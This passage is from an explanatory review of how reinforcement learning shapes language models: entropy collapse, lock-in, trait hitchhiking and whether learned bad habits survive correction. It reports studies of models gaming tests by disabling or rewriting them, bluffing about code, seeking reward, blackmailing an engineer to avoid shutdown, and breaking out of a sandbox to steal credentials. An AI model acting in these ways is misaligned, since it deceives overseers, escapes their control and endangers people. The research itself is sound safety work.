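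Short episodes may carry a similar risk if their rewards depend on predictions. A company that wants a model to maximize profit over a year can't wait a year after every attempt, so it might reward actions that look likely to increase profit. Carlsmith points out that the model could then learn to care about profit long after the episode ends, or only about the evaluator's opinion. Evaluators may also fail to distinguish a good long-term aim from a harmful one, because both can look equally promising at the time.

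Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he expects reinforcement learning to run over "a week or a month at most". He therefore predicts that, by default, a model will learn to seek reward within that period and to hack it where possible. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. Shah thinks deception learned on short tasks could plausibly generalize to such goals, but he doesn't expect this by default.

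Carlsmith and Shah agree that training gives no direct reward for aims beyond the episode. They differ in emphasis on how a model will generalize from the episodes it has seen. Changing γ wouldn't settle that, because γ = 1 already gives full weight to every reward within the episode, and rewards after it aren't counted. A model that cares only about the current task and one that also cares about the years after it could earn the same reward if those aims never conflict during training. As in Geodesic's model of competing motives, the reward alone then can't determine which aim the model ends up with.

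The time a model spends on a task in use is also a poor guide to the length of its training episodes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole attempts before restoring limited access. According to the report, the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A model could be this persistent without having any aim that extends beyond the task.

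## Do language models settle early on one strategy during reward training?

Reward training usually narrows a language model's behavior. The model's attempts at a task vary widely at first, but later nearly all of them follow the same approach. This is a problem only if the model could learn a better approach. Lock-in then begins because the model now rarely makes the attempts that would lead to the better one. All of this can happen while the reward stays the same.

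### Entropy collapse

Researchers measure this variety by policy entropy. For a single choice with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Four equally likely options have an entropy of 1.39. The entropy falls to 0.17 if one option has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, and to 0 if the model always picks the same option. For a language model, researchers average the entropy over the tokens it writes. Some decline is healthy, because a model that has learned to produce the right answer needs to try fewer alternatives. In entropy collapse, entropy falls so early and steeply that the model stops trying alternatives while it could still improve a lot.

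Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a simple formula linked entropy to test scores across models from several families:

R = −a e^H + b

Here R is the score, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. As entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the score rises from 0.44 to 0.58. Even if entropy then falls to 0, the score can reach only 0.6. In the paper's runs, about three quarters of the score improvement and about three quarters of the entropy loss came in the first twelfth of training.

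The formula describes runs in which nobody tried to control entropy, and it doesn't prove that low entropy causes the ceiling, because a model that had learned everything it could would also have low entropy. Changing the entropy directly gives better evidence. Cui and colleagues calculated that entropy falls when the options a model already favors earn above-average reward, and rises when a rare option does. A small share of tokens caused most of the fall. When the researchers restrained the updates on those tokens, entropy stayed higher and final scores improved.

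So the ordinary runs had stopped at worse policies than the models could have learned. They might eventually have improved, because a policy with very low entropy still has a small chance of sampling a different kind of response. The models gave a single response to each problem, so the narrowing didn't require multiple turns.

Some strategies disappear even though they give correct answers. In the mathematical model in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a way of writing a solution becomes more likely only if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and even a correct solution can fall below it. Easy, general methods such as brute-force calculation therefore spread, while harder methods that suit only one field become rarer.

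Suppose a general method solves 80% of problems of every type, while a specialized one solves every geometry problem and nothing else. If a tenth of the problems are geometry, the best policy uses both methods and solves 82%. But the specialized method solves only 10% of problems overall, so if each update shifts the model's choice of method on all problems together, training removes that method before the model learns to use it only for geometry.

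### Repetition over many turns

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more damaging kind of narrowing, in which the reward falls. The researchers trained small language models on simple games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At first the models reasoned about each situation in varied ways, and their scores rose. Later they repeated the same phrases regardless of the situation, and their performance collapsed. The researchers named this the echo trap. One early warning was that different attempts at the same task began to earn nearly identical rewards.

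That warning sign matters because GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Two attempts that score 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of 1 and −1, and so do two that score 0.52 and 0.50, although the smaller difference may be mostly noise. Wang and colleagues made training more stable by concentrating on tasks where the rewards varied most. Repetitive reasoning also appeared in their bandit game, which has only a single choice, so long episodes can't be the only cause. The collapsed runs did not recover while the researchers watched, but that doesn't establish lock-in.

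Long episodes could still make narrowing more harmful. Suppose a good line of research requires three unusual decisions, and the model makes each one with a probability of 10%. It finds that line of research in one attempt out of 1,000. If each probability falls to 2%, the model finds it in one attempt out of 125,000, which is 125 times less often.

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images. It could use tools for up to 75 turns per attempt. During training, entropy fell sharply, the reward stopped rising, and the agent increasingly repeated a narrow set of research habits. Further training with the same settings brought little improvement.

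The researchers then restarted training from the checkpoint saved at update 20, before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus. The restarted run explored more and reached higher scores, so the plateau hadn't been the limit of what the agent could learn.

This looks like a persistent bad policy, but we can't tell from the rescue how persistent it was. Tai and colleagues discarded the collapsed policy, so they didn't test whether it could have recovered with the entropy bonus, or with many more updates and no bonus. The intervention also changed several things at once. The first score after the restart came from a test with a 75-turn limit, and the extra turns may have raised it.

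Unlike most work on entropy collapse, this study also varied the horizon. The main run began with a smaller limit on turns and raised it in stages. In a separate run, the agent had all 75 turns from the start. It scored about as well as an agent limited to 25 turns early on, but its scores then declined. Tai and colleagues suggest that a weak agent uses the extra turns for unproductive actions after losing track of the answer, so each attempt takes longer and the agent learns little from it.

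The comparison supports a gradual increase, but it involves few runs. A stronger model also guided the agent in the 75-turn run by scoring the tokens the agent wrote, and the two runs may have differed in how long this guidance lasted. The horizon alone therefore may not explain the decline. Discounting doesn't explain it either, because the discount factor did not change.

### Does training add strategies or only select them?

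If reward training only chooses among strategies that the base model already has, every strategy it discards is one it can't easily replace. Researchers test this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a base model solves every problem in a test 2% of the time. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it solves 99.4% of them at least once, a measure called Pass@256. After training, it solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Its success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%, but its Pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

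Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them when both had many. The base models could already produce most of the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes good solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems a model can solve.

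One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may guess some correct answers despite wrong reasoning, which makes the range of problems it can solve look wider than it is. Guessing matters less for code, where a program has to pass its tests.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued instead that most training runs stop too early. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model beat its base model even when both were allowed many attempts. It improved most on tasks where the base model was weakest, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model never solved.

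"Prolonged" in that study means more updates, not a longer horizon. The result suggests that some early plateaus reflect slow correction, but extra training may not have been enough on its own, because Liu and colleagues also worked to keep entropy from collapsing and periodically reset the reference model that training encourages the policy to stay close to.

#### When the model acts over many turns

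Training seems to have more room to improve on the base model in tasks with many turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents with GRPO on four kinds of task, including database queries and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole. The trained agents kept outperforming their base models as the number of attempts increased, whereas trained models in the single-turn experiments lost their lead.

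The likely explanation is that many small changes add up. If training makes each of 30 good steps twice as likely, the whole sequence becomes about a billion times as likely, even though the base model could easily have taken any single step. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect in computer terminal tasks. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual commands only slightly lower probability than its own. But the trained agent's successful attempts were about e^228, or 10^99, times as likely under its own policy as under the base model's. The corresponding factor for the base model's successful attempts was only about e^26.

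Over many turns, selecting existing behaviors is hard to separate from learning new ones, because an agent may be able to perform every step of a solution and still have practically no chance of producing them in sequence.

The trained agent made better attempts, but its individual actions were usually no better than the base model's. When Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same situations, the trained agent chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, however, its next action was better in 67.3% of coding cases and 65.7% of FrozenLake cases. Starting from the same inserted mistakes, it finished 38.5% of coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

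During training on the coding task, the reward for complete attempts rose by 0.331 while the quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. The reward did little to discourage poor steps, because a faulty draft didn't lower it if the agent repaired the draft before the end. In FrozenLake, the researchers valued each action with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, so a detour counted as a worse choice. But GRPO had scored only whether the attempt succeeded, so a detour that still reached the goal didn't reduce the agent's reward. Part of the decline in step quality may therefore come from measuring the agent by an objective it wasn't trained on.

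With eight attempts per task, the trained agent's lead over the base model shrank as Zhu and colleagues lowered the limit on turns, and on some tasks the base model did better. They then also varied the limit during training, a method they call BudgetMix RL. The resulting agents did better across different limits, and their individual actions worsened less. So the horizon used in training affected what the agents learned, although this result doesn't show that a long horizon kept them in a policy that was bad for the reward.

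### Traits that the reward doesn't target

Narrowing can also spread habits that are not themselves rewarded. If polite answers happen to be correct more often than rude ones, rewarding correctness will make a model more polite. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection.

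Let s be a score for how strongly one response shows the trait, and T the average of s over all the model's responses. Let ω be the factor by which an update changes a response's probability. If the new probability is ω times the old one, the new average is the old average of ωs, and the change is

ΔT = average of ωs − average of s

Because probabilities always add up to 1, the average of ω is 1. The difference is therefore exactly the covariance between ω and s:

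ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

For example, suppose 30% of responses are polite, and an update makes each of them 1.1 times as likely. The share of polite responses rises to 33%, and the covariance is 0.03. The reward determines which responses become more likely, although it doesn't appear in the equation.

The full equation has a second term for traits whose score changes even when the response doesn't. This term is zero for politeness, because a given text is equally polite whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can matter for traits defined by a model's internal activity, because training may change how the model represents the same text.

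#### Following wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter model that answered four-option arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then measured how often the model's answer changed to match when they changed a wrong hint.

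After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. In the other runs, including one with no hints, the hints' effect ended near zero. This makes sense for hints that are right 25% of the time, because a random guess among four options is right just as often. The covariance estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

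The run with 50% accurate hints could be an example of a persistent bad policy. Always following the hint earns 0.5 per question on average, while doing the arithmetic correctly earns 1. If the small model could have learned the arithmetic, it settled on the worse strategy. But 100 updates are too few to distinguish a temporary shortcut from a lasting one. Each question takes only one response, so the horizon played no part.

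The researchers also tracked 15 features inside a model with 2 billion parameters as it learned to solve word problems. Features associated with success before training generally became stronger, and those associated with failure became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving afterward. The estimates again matched the measured changes closely, with a correlation of 0.98. The researchers froze the part of the model where they measured the features so that the second term of the equation would be zero, but freezing it may be impractical in real training.

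The close match is partly expected because the Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. The experiments show that researchers can estimate the covariance from a manageable number of samples. But that estimate can't predict how common a trait will be many updates ahead, because the covariance changes as the model does. A trait can stop spreading once all the successful responses share it, or become less common if a better strategy appears without it.

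Soubki and colleagues could calculate everything exactly in a tabular version with 512 tasks and 16 possible responses to each. Traits spread if they were associated with quality and declined if they were associated with poor quality, although the reward was the same in every run. A trait that no response shows can't spread, even if it would have been strongly associated with success. A model's behavior before reward training therefore matters, as it did in Geodesic's toy model.

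Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why a trait goes together with reward. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training setups. If it can identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait, developers could remove that pressure instead of only penalizing the trait. The framework concerns which traits become more common, and such a trait may belong to a policy that earns low reward, the highest reward, or something in between.

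### A race between honesty and bluffing

The clearest case of slow correction in a language model comes from a task that rewards bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a short program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward of b, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. A model could instead answer "buggy" and give an input meant to make the program fail, which earned r if the program failed and nothing if it didn't.

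Suppose the program does have a bug. Answering "correct" is then a bluff that earns b for certain. If the model's attempts to find a failing input work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Whenever a GRPO group contains both kinds of answer, the update favors honesty on average if

pr/b > 1

and bluffing if this ratio is below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, since the division moves the threshold.

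Most of the experiments replaced programs with logic puzzles of the same structure, which are easier to generate and check. Honesty here means how often the model gave the true verdict when it could have bluffed.

#### Falling and recovering

Just below the threshold, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs. It then recovered to between 68% and 85% by update 160, although the reward had not changed. Honesty recovered because the success rate of the model's honest attempts rose from 77% to about 87%, which lifted the ratio above 1 and made honesty earn more reward than bluffing.

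The researchers call this a race because the model improves only while it still makes honest attempts, and bluffing can replace those attempts first. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered and the other had not after 100 updates. Their mathematical model put the chance of recovery at this ratio between 15% and 59%, so the outcome of a single run depended largely on luck.

To confirm the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, as often as they had succeeded at the start of training. The expected reward for an honest attempt was the same at first, but improving no longer raised it. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker ended honest and two were undecided, while all nine with the lottery ended up bluffing.

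The trap resembles the two-state world, where leaving home is worthwhile only once the agent has learned to stay away. A language model likewise benefits from trying only once it has learned to try well. More exploration alone may not free the model, because while the ratio is below 1, each group that contains both kinds of answer still tends to push it towards bluffing.

#### Which collapses are bad policies?

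Collapses at lower ratios looked permanent, with at most 3% of answers honest at the end. But at a ratio of 0.80, bluffing probably earned more reward than any other policy the model could learn. Honesty would have earned more only if the success rate rose above 96%, and training elsewhere had brought this model only to about 87%. In the lottery runs, bluffing was always the best policy below the threshold, because skill did not increase the reward.

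The run that failed at 0.93 is different because its ratio would have been about 1.05 with a success rate of 87%. A better policy was therefore possible, and another run from the same starting model reached it. The failure could reflect lock-in or very slow correction, but 100 updates are too few to distinguish them.

A later experiment shows more directly that the same reward can lead to two different outcomes. On harder puzzles, honesty in three runs at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4% and 15%, and had recovered to only 20% to 47% after 160 updates. In three other runs, the model was first rewarded only for proven answers. After it switched to the same reward as the first three runs, its honesty stayed at or above 67%. The early phase had raised its success rate from 66% to 77%, which put the ratio at 1.07.

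#### Pressure from other tasks

Honesty can also fall at first when it pays more than bluffing. In the code experiments, many programs had no bug, so "correct" was the right answer. Updates on those programs also made the model more likely to answer "correct" on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore extended the condition for an update to increase honesty:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on the cases where the model still gives both answers, and κ is the pull from the other programs. This pull fades once the model reliably recognizes them, so a run may start below the full threshold and end above it.

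At a ratio of 1.25, honesty on buggy programs fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended. When the researchers trained only on buggy programs, honesty no longer fell, and the model answered honestly 92% of the time after ten updates, compared with 26% before the change. But by update 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy. Rewarding honesty too heavily had a similar side effect. At a ratio of 3, the two models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs after 100 updates.

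The models that had collapsed into bluffing could still distinguish opposite cases internally, but their answers no longer reflected the difference. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on the easier puzzles. When they applied it to the collapsed models, it still ranked a random pair of opposite cases correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

All of this happened within single responses, with no later turns to discount, so the slow recoveries came from the reward, the model's changing skill and competition between tasks.

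### Does training make models seek reward?

A model may also settle on a motive rather than a method. It could learn to do whatever it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. As with the competing motives in Geodesic's toy model, training can't distinguish this model from one that follows the developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

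Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what the model believes. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behavior shows whose preference the model follows. A single set of documents wouldn't be enough, because simply mentioning a style might make the model use it more.

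The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Its preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents said about the grader.

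| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the earlier version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its level without them. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty generally more prominent, which is why the difference between the two copies is more informative than either figure. Two other checks support the method. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards showed a difference of 86 points on a coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a second model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly, changed far less.

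These results show a tendency that grew during training, which is different from slow correction or lock-in. The late version of o3 may have been behaving correctly by the standard of the reward. The researchers didn't compare different horizons, so the trend could come from the amount of training, the kinds of task or the way the graders worked.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made a first attempt to repeat the finding elsewhere, using the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear.

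The two results are compatible. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, and a model has to know something about graders before it can aim to please them. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with both the amount of training and a model's awareness of its situation. But the failed replication shows that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't always produce the effect, and the evidence that the effect grows during training comes from a single run.

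## Do bad habits survive after the reward that taught them is corrected?

When developers find that a reward has taught a model a bad habit, they can change the training in three ways, and each tests something different.

- **Removal:** they take out the faulty reward, so the habit no longer earns anything extra.
- **Penalty:** they subtract reward whenever the habit appears.
- **Transfer:** they train the model to behave well in other situations, then check whether it has also dropped the habit where it learned it.

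Penalizing a habit is the only direct test of whether it resists correction. Removing the reward that taught the habit may leave it in place because the new reward doesn't depend on it. If the habit survives training on good behavior in other settings, the good behavior didn't generalize, but the model never lost reward for the habit itself.

### What a penalty does that removal doesn't

Suppose a model can either use a verbal tic in an answer or leave it out, and the answers are otherwise equally good. As in Geodesic's toy model, each update changes the preference for an option by 0.1 times its probability times its advantage. Once developers remove the reward for the tic, both advantages are zero, so a tic that appears in 99% of answers stays at 99%. No other policy would earn more under the new reward, so this isn't lock-in.

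A penalty of 0.2 makes the tic a mistake by the model's own objective, and the gradient begins to remove it.

| Answers with the tic at the start | After removal | Updates until a penalty of 0.2 brings it to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | about 330 |
| 99% | 99% | about 2,700 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | about 25,000 |

A habit that appears in more of the model's answers takes longer to correct because the model more rarely produces the answers that would get more reward. These figures assume exact gradients. If the tic starts in 99.9% of answers, a GRPO learner that draws 16 attempts at a time would learn nothing from 98% of its groups, because the tic would appear in every attempt. The calculation covers single answers, so it has no discount factor.

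Some correction methods also limit how far the model moves from its original policy. *IR³* (2026) infers which reward a trained model seems to optimize and splits it into a clean part and a hacking part. It proposes either training on the clean part alone (a removal) or subtracting the hacking part (a penalty). The removal version includes a term that keeps the corrected policy close to the original one.

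Such a term can preserve the habit. If β is the term's weight and d is the penalty for the habit, the habit's odds under the best policy are its old odds times e^(−d/β). With β = 0.1 and d = 0.2, a habit that started at 99% probability settles at 93%, however long training continues. Reducing that probability below 1% would require a penalty of about 0.92.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal tic spread through several of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

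The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose instructions were to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction to be playful explained only part of this. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. The comparison doesn't show whether this reward favored the creatures themselves or a playful style that often came with them. The second case would be trait hitchhiking.

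The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but the model also used the words more often without that instruction. The increase was by nearly the same factor, though from a much lower starting point. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

Some of the models' outputs then became training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which developers often take from earlier models. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

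OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favored the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex that forbids mentioning such creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

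None of this tested whether the habit resists correction. Retiring Nerdy removed the prompt that produced the most mentions of goblins, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the drop to any retraining of GPT-5.4. The Codex instruction doesn't change the trained model either, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction so the model can mention the creatures again. The changes to the reward and the data could remove the habit from later models, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after those changes.

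The account leaves out the discount factor and the length of training episodes, but neither is needed to explain the habit. A mention of a goblin can be rewarded within the response that contains it, so a verbal habit can last through several releases without a long horizon.

### Inherited habits

GPT-5.5's goblins are a case of transmission, in which a habit spreads from one model to another through training data, rather than persistence, in which a single model keeps a habit through further training. GPT-5.5 may also have learned the habit afresh, since it began training before OpenAI had identified the reward that taught it. If each new model learns from the outputs of the last, a habit could keep returning even if it is easy to train out of each model.

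Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured transmission in a small arithmetic task. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The problem is in one file and the test that checks the answer is in another. The model can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the numbers or disabling the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while the researchers separately check whether the answer is right.

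They first collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As is common, they kept only the examples that passed the test. This removed failures but not successful cheating, so about 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples were cheats. Models trained to imitate this data still almost never cheated.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. After imitating the cheats, several of the others began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one 7-billion-parameter model cheated in 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after the imitation stage.

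The 7-billion-parameter model had apparently inherited both a tendency to cheat and a particular way of doing it. Almost all of its cheats disabled the check, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number.

The reward favored cheating throughout, so cheating grew through ordinary learning, not because correction failed. Khalifa and colleagues also tried penalizing cheating, which kept it below 20% without hurting task performance. The penalty seems to have acted while the habit was still growing, so the result shows that a penalty can contain an inherited habit, which may be easier than removing an established one.

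### Incomplete corrections

A habit can also seem to survive correction because the correction left the reward for it in place. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models looked for loopholes in simulated rules, such as those for pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, while patches closed the loopholes they found. The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five of these simulations. The best scores mostly came early, but the models kept finding new loopholes until training ended.

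Later outputs often used the same exploit, reworded to comply with the patches. Many patches had changed the visible wording of a rule but left the exploit rewarded, so the models had no incentive to stop using it. The paper calls these extended runs "long-horizon", by which it means more training iterations, not longer episodes or a higher γ.

A habit that stops earning reward can disappear quickly and then return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that earned a reward of 0.5 if its program compiled and another 3 if the program passed every test. The model could also rewrite the tests. It often did so in roughly the first ten training steps, but its programs usually failed the new tests too. It then switched to writing honest solutions. When these didn't earn enough reward either, it went back to rewriting the tests with a different strategy.

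The model gave up the unrewarded habit easily, but the habit was new and probably not well established. A developer who checked only during the honest phase might have thought the problem was solved. The loophole stayed open the whole time, so the return of the habit doesn't show that it would have survived a repaired reward.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on penalties in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing, using a reward model that predicts which responses people prefer. Without penalties, the reward kept rising while scores on outside tests eventually fell. Patterns that the reward model favored spread to most responses and even to the trained models' reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score.

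One method has a language model periodically examine recent attempts and write a penalty for each bad pattern that the reward seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every attempt. This suppressed the patterns, allowed longer training and improved the outside scores.

The penalties are responses to patterns that have already appeared, so this is a partial test of whether habits can be corrected, and they were. But the penalties arrive throughout training, so few habits have time to form fully. The gains also held in multi-turn training, but Baldo and colleagues don't report whether habits took longer to remove there.

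### Safety training that works only in chat

The best-known transfer test appears in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). The researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to hack, and it also began to deceive and sabotage in situations unrelated to the hacks.

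The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, based on human judgments of chat responses. According to The Decoder, the model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks.

The safety training took place mostly in chat, where the model had few chances to misbehave as it did when programming, and so little reward to lose by it. The result shows that good behavior in chat didn't carry over to programming. It doesn't show that the habit resisted correction, or how quickly the misbehavior would have disappeared under a penalty in the programming tasks themselves.

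*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how easily a developer could miss the remaining problem. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior like this can cause broad misbehavior, called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. It gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but when they added a prompt that resembled the original coding data, it again gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

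Other experiments found emergent misalignment easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning was enough, but limits this claim to emergent misalignment rather than misbehavior in general. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but much of this apparent cure came from differences in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. This reversibility is evidence against lock-in, but the effect of response length shows that a fast recovery can reflect a superficial cue.

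These last three studies used supervised fine-tuning to create and remove the misbehavior, so they had no reward to correct and no discount factor that could have slowed the correction.

#### What carried over in Claude's training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of a similar gap in Anthropic's models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether some reward had encouraged this, but now mostly blame safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When the model had tools and faced a dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction.

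As evidence, they found that further reinforcement learning made the models more aligned. If they are right, the blackmail wasn't mainly a habit learned from a faulty reward, and we can learn little from its removal about how such habits end.

It does show which training carries over. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

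| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the model declines | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where it also reasons about its values | 30 | about 3% |
| The same approach with more data | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, since the user faced the dilemma and the model had no action to take. But it matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data, and did better on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the test score without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who penalizes a habit only in the cases the test covers may stop it from appearing in the test while leaving most of it in place.

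### A model that cheats when there is a grader

Anthropic later trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 of its production environments that it knew were exploitable, to see what might happen if a company did little to prevent reward hacking (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). The model learned to hack, and its misconduct went far beyond the training tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. Hacker-Opus also gave advice on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader.

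The model misbehaved mostly in settings where it could see a grader or a way to earn a high score, and it appeared aligned elsewhere. This would make a transfer test very hard to interpret, because safety training in conversations without a grader would have almost nothing to correct, and the model would do well in them both before and after. To learn whether the habit can be removed, developers would have to penalize it on graded tasks, and Qi and colleagues don't report such a test. They do say that reward hacking is hard to get rid of during very large amounts of reinforcement learning, but they mainly describe the difficulty of finding and closing loopholes.

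They also found no evidence that the model sought reward beyond the current episode, which fits the argument that training doesn't directly reward such aims. The published results don't show whether longer episodes would have changed this, because they compare the model before and after training on exploitable environments rather than models with different episode lengths.

### Good habits that last

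If training can make good habits durable, the same methods might make bad ones durable too. To test whether their improvements lasted, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model further with reinforcement learning. Three had first been trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, and they kept their advantage over the fourth. However, the further training rewarded harmless behavior, so it also favored the good habits. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage hacking.

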